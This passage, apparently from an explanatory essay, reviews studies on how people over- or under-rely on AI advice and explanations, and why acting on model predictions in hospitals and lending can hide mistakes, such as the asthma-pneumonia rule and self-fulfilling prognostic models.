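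People also make mistakes by resisting correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. A remedy that only makes people more resistant to all advice could make them miss correct advice more often.

### Showing how reliable the model is

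People would find it easier to decide when to trust a model if they knew how often it was right in similar cases, for example that "for patients over 80, this model's diagnoses of pneumonia were right 45% of the time." An overall figure is not enough. Khanna and colleagues told their students that the AI was more than 70% accurate, and the students still relied on it too much. None of the experiments described here tested a display of accuracy in similar cases. Such a display would also miss faults that nobody suspects, because someone has to think of comparing patients by age first.

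Several of them did test the AI's own probabilities, which are easier to provide. These may have helped people correct wrong advice in the visual puzzles, but they did not improve overall accuracy in the logic questions, where the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

Khanna and colleagues compared a single recommendation with a display of two drugs and their probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. They conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, because explaining wrong advice cost 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. But the difference between these two figures is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The accuracy figures themselves suggest a different reading:

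| When the AI was wrong | Single recommendation | Two drugs with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| Advice and explanation | 7.3% | 11.6% |

Students who saw probabilities did better whether or not they also saw an explanation, perhaps because the second drug was sometimes the correct one. When the AI was right, they did three to four points worse. Probabilities therefore seem to make people more cautious in general, which helps if the AI is often wrong.

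Seeing the outcomes of past decisions might teach people when to trust a model, though some doctors keep following wrong classifications even after seeing outcomes.

### Giving explanations or advice selectively

If explanations help in some cases and do harm in others, a system could show them only where they are likely to help. Khanna and colleagues calculated that explaining only when the AI is very confident would bring a gain of 4.4 points, and explaining only to less skilled users would bring 4.7, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything to everyone.

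These figures appear to be averages over the cases that would get an explanation. The confidence policy covers 52% of cases and the skill policy covers half of the users. Averaged over all cases, the gains would be about 2.3 and 2.4 points, which is less than the gain from explaining everything. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, since its advice was right 74.4% of the time when it was very confident and 73.4% overall. Nobody in the experiment used either policy, so selective explanation remains untested.

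*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding the advice itself. In the experiment, clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The system withheld predictions likely to do harm and told the clinicians when it did. This reduced the harm overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition the patient had. The experiment assumed that the system could identify the harmful predictions, which is the hardest part in practice.

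Another approach is to have people answer smaller sub-questions without showing them the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which the AI was unsure. People's accuracy stayed close to its unaided level whether the AI was right or wrong, so the sub-questions avoided overreliance but didn't help much on these difficult questions. Showing people the AI's two best answers instead raised their accuracy when the AI was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

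### Finding the bias before anyone uses the model

All of these remedies rely on a busy user to catch the model's mistakes one case at a time. Jabbour recommends that researchers carefully check models for bias before deployment. To check whether a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in older patients, a tester can take past patients who did not have pneumonia and compare how often the model diagnoses it in those under and over 80.

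Developers can then correct the model. Xu and colleagues trained theirs to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in laypeople's accuracy between the two groups of patients fell from 3.3 points to 1.7, without anyone having to spot a bias in an explanation.

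## Learning from outcomes after acting on a model's advice

When a doctor follows a model's advice, the advice changes who gets treated and therefore which outcomes the doctor sees. So although the doctor often finds out later what happened to the patient, that experience may not correct a false belief about causes.

### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so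 well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's lecture slides, *Transparent ML* (2017), add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The causal diagram has three paths from asthma to death:

- asthma → death, which raises the risk
- asthma → intensive care → death, which lowers it
- asthma → earlier visit to a doctor → death, which also lowers it

In the records, the two protective paths outweighed the harmful one. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" may therefore have correctly described asthma's total effect, as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients as they always had. Acting on the rule would make it false, since a hospital that sends these patients home because they seem to be at low risk removes the arrow from asthma to intensive care.

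Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it, compared with 11% of other patients. A model trained on the old records gives asthma patients a 5% risk, and an explanation correctly shows that asthma lowered the prediction. If the hospital then treats 1,000 asthma patients at home, 250 die instead of 50. The model estimated the risk of death under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know the risk under an intervention, sending the patient home.

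The researchers decided not to use the project's most accurate models, its neural networks, on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had a low death rate because doctors treated them aggressively. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, suggests that the old networks had probably learned similar patterns without anyone noticing.

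An expert can repair a readable model by setting the weight for asthma to zero or making it positive. But if almost every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records contain little evidence about how large a positive weight should be.

Outcomes would probably expose this mistake eventually, because patients the model had rated as safe would die at home. But when a model wrongly predicts a bad outcome, acting on the prediction can hide the mistake.

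### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict who will survive for six months, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who would benefit more from it.

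The next table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group. AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two outcomes. Here it is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. For a model with a single yes-or-no feature, AUC is the average of the two percentages above it in the table.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
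|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours | 58% | 70% |
| Share of deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours | 62.5% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model's AUC improves. An explanation that fast growth lowers the chance of survival would also look more convincing than before.

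Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this result holds more generally. If a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only patients with good predicted outcomes, and the treatment harms nobody, the model's AUC cannot fall, even though every patient who loses an effective treatment is worse off. The proof covers models with one yes-or-no feature and assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

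A model's AUC can also fall because doctors act on its predictions and prevent the outcome. If they give preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, some of the predicted attacks never happen, and the model appears less accurate. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a useful model.

Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, for example, half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, because it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment had no effect. Poor calibration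 therefore shows that something has changed, but the hospital still has to find out whether patients are doing better or worse. If it just retrains the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 30%, the model passes the check and the harmful policy continues.

Intensive care provides more extreme cases. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that learning suffers even if the patient would have died anyway, because the death resulted from the decision and so can't confirm the forecast. Withholding a treatment can also hide improvements in it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes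 stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If better machines made ECMO worthwhile for these patients, nobody would notice, because none of them would receive it.

A lender's records can sustain a false belief even if the lender's decisions change nobody's finances. Suppose a loan officer wrongly thinks that a higher credit limit at another bank makes people better able to repay. The lender sees repayments only from borrowers it approves. Among approved borrowers with the same income and savings, one more unit of credit limit is still associated with half a unit more repayment capacity, as in the original records, so each new batch of loans seems to confirm the officer's belief.

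### Physicians with a wrong classification and the right evidence

In these examples, the evidence that would correct the belief is missing or hard to see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct an AI system's mistake when they could collect the evidence themselves. The physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease with a drug that had not yet been proven effective. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

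The labels were wrong because both groups responded to the drug in the same way. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates in percentage points.

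| Experiment and label | Share of patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and rated it about 20 points higher for them (p < 0.001). In Experiment 1, their average rating for the other group was almost exactly right, but many of those patients did not get a drug that would have helped them. In Experiment 2, the physicians wrongly believed the labels and also thought a useless drug worked.

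The second mistake is an illusion of causality, the belief that two unrelated events are causally connected (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015, *Illusions of causality*). According to *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, the illusion is stronger when the outcome is common and when people use the supposed cause often. Both conditions held for patients with the "high sensitivity" label.

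The treatment rates show what an average physician in Experiment 2 would have seen:

| Label | Given the drug | Recovered with it | Not given the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Low sensitivity | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

In the first group, the physician sees more than three times as many recoveries with the drug as without it, because more patients received it. Someone who counts recoveries will conclude that the drug works, but the recovery rate is 70% in every case.

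But counting can't be the whole explanation. In the second group there were more recoveries without the drug, yet the physicians gave it an average rating of 47.2. Some may have considered only the patients they treated, or chosen a number near the middle of the scale, which was marked "moderately effective". The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70, so some physicians may have reported the recovery rate among treated patients without subtracting the rate among the others. However, the rate among treated patients was the same for both labels, so this doesn't explain the gap of about 20 points between the labels.

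*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), an earlier study with laypeople, helps to explain the gap. In it, 99 internet users did a similar task with a drug that worked equally well for everyone. The labels were again wrong, but the instructions did not mention AI. Participants who believed that money was short gave the drug less often to patients labelled less sensitive, and rated it as less effective for them. Participants with an ample budget treated both groups about equally often, so they had balanced evidence, but they still rated the drug as more effective for the supposedly sensitive patients. The label therefore seems to affect judgement directly as well as through the choice of whom to treat. In a second experiment, 170 psychology students also rated a useless drug as more effective for patients labelled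 sensitive.

### How far the physicians' results apply

The task was artificial, since real doctors know a patient's history, can choose among several treatments and usually understand the disease. The participants joined through an online survey platform and reported their profession themselves, although they confirmed it in two separate questions. The rating scale may also have exaggerated the illusion. *Reducing the causal illusion* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) notes that people give lower ratings on a scale from −100 to 100 than on one from 0 to 100.

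No group of physicians worked without AI labels, so the experiments can't show how much the AI system contributed to physicians' belief that the useless drug worked. People develop illusions of causality without AI, and the laypeople's results suggest that labels from another source can have a similar effect. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely in Experiment 1, the only one that measured this.

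Vinas and colleagues also consider whether the physicians behaved sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these participants whether the AI had been validated. This is a good defence of the first few decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. However, calling a patient "highly sensitive" to a drug does imply that the drug has some effect.

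The physicians saw labels but no explanations, so the study is evidence about the effects of advice and only indirect evidence about the effects of explanations. An explanation such as "this patient's blood type makes them sensitive" might have strengthened the false belief, as explanations did in the salary experiments, or might have given a sceptical physician something to check. Nobody has tested either possibility with this task.

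### Collecting outcomes that can correct a belief

A user who wants to learn from outcomes needs comparable cases in which nobody followed the advice. If a physician in Experiment 2 had treated half of each group, they would have seen about 10 or 11 recoveries among 15 treated patients and the same among 15 untreated ones, so even the raw counts would have suggested that the drug had no effect.

People can learn to make this comparison. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas and colleagues offered some participants up to £2 for accurately rating a useless treatment. The money made no clear difference, even when participants knew about it from the start. Instructions on how to judge a causal relationship did reduce the illusion that the treatment worked, in the conditions where that illusion is usually strongest. Such training usually advises people to observe cases both with and without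 the possible cause and compare them.

For each group that the model distinguishes, the user can record four numbers: how many people received the treatment, how many of them recovered, how many did not receive it, and how many of those recovered. The user can then compare the two recovery rates, though either may be unreliable if it is based on only a handful of cases. With only six or seven untreated patients, a true recovery rate of 70% could easily appear as around 50% or 90%.

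In a real hospital, the untreated patients may not be comparable. If doctors send home only the mildest asthma cases, a low death rate at home is weak evidence of what would happen to the rest. Adjustment can't correct for signs of severity that the doctors noticed but never wrote down. Random assignment could, but it would mean denying intensive care to some asthma patients, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to obtain better data usually isn't ethical.

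It may still be ethical to randomise access to the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and the others cannot. All clinicians still make their own decisions, and the researchers compare the two groups' patient outcomes rather than the accuracy of the predictions. This is more reliable than comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction, because other treatments and policies may have changed in the meantime. If such a trial isn't feasible, a smaller clinical study may be the next best option.

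A lender can approve a small random share of applicants who score just below the cut-off of −1, keeping the loans small enough that a default would do little damage. Their repayments would show whether the cut-off is too strict. Testing whether a higher credit limit helps people repay requires a different comparison. If another bank raised the limits of a randomly chosen group of customers as a promotion, the lender could compare their loan repayments with those of the bank's other customers.
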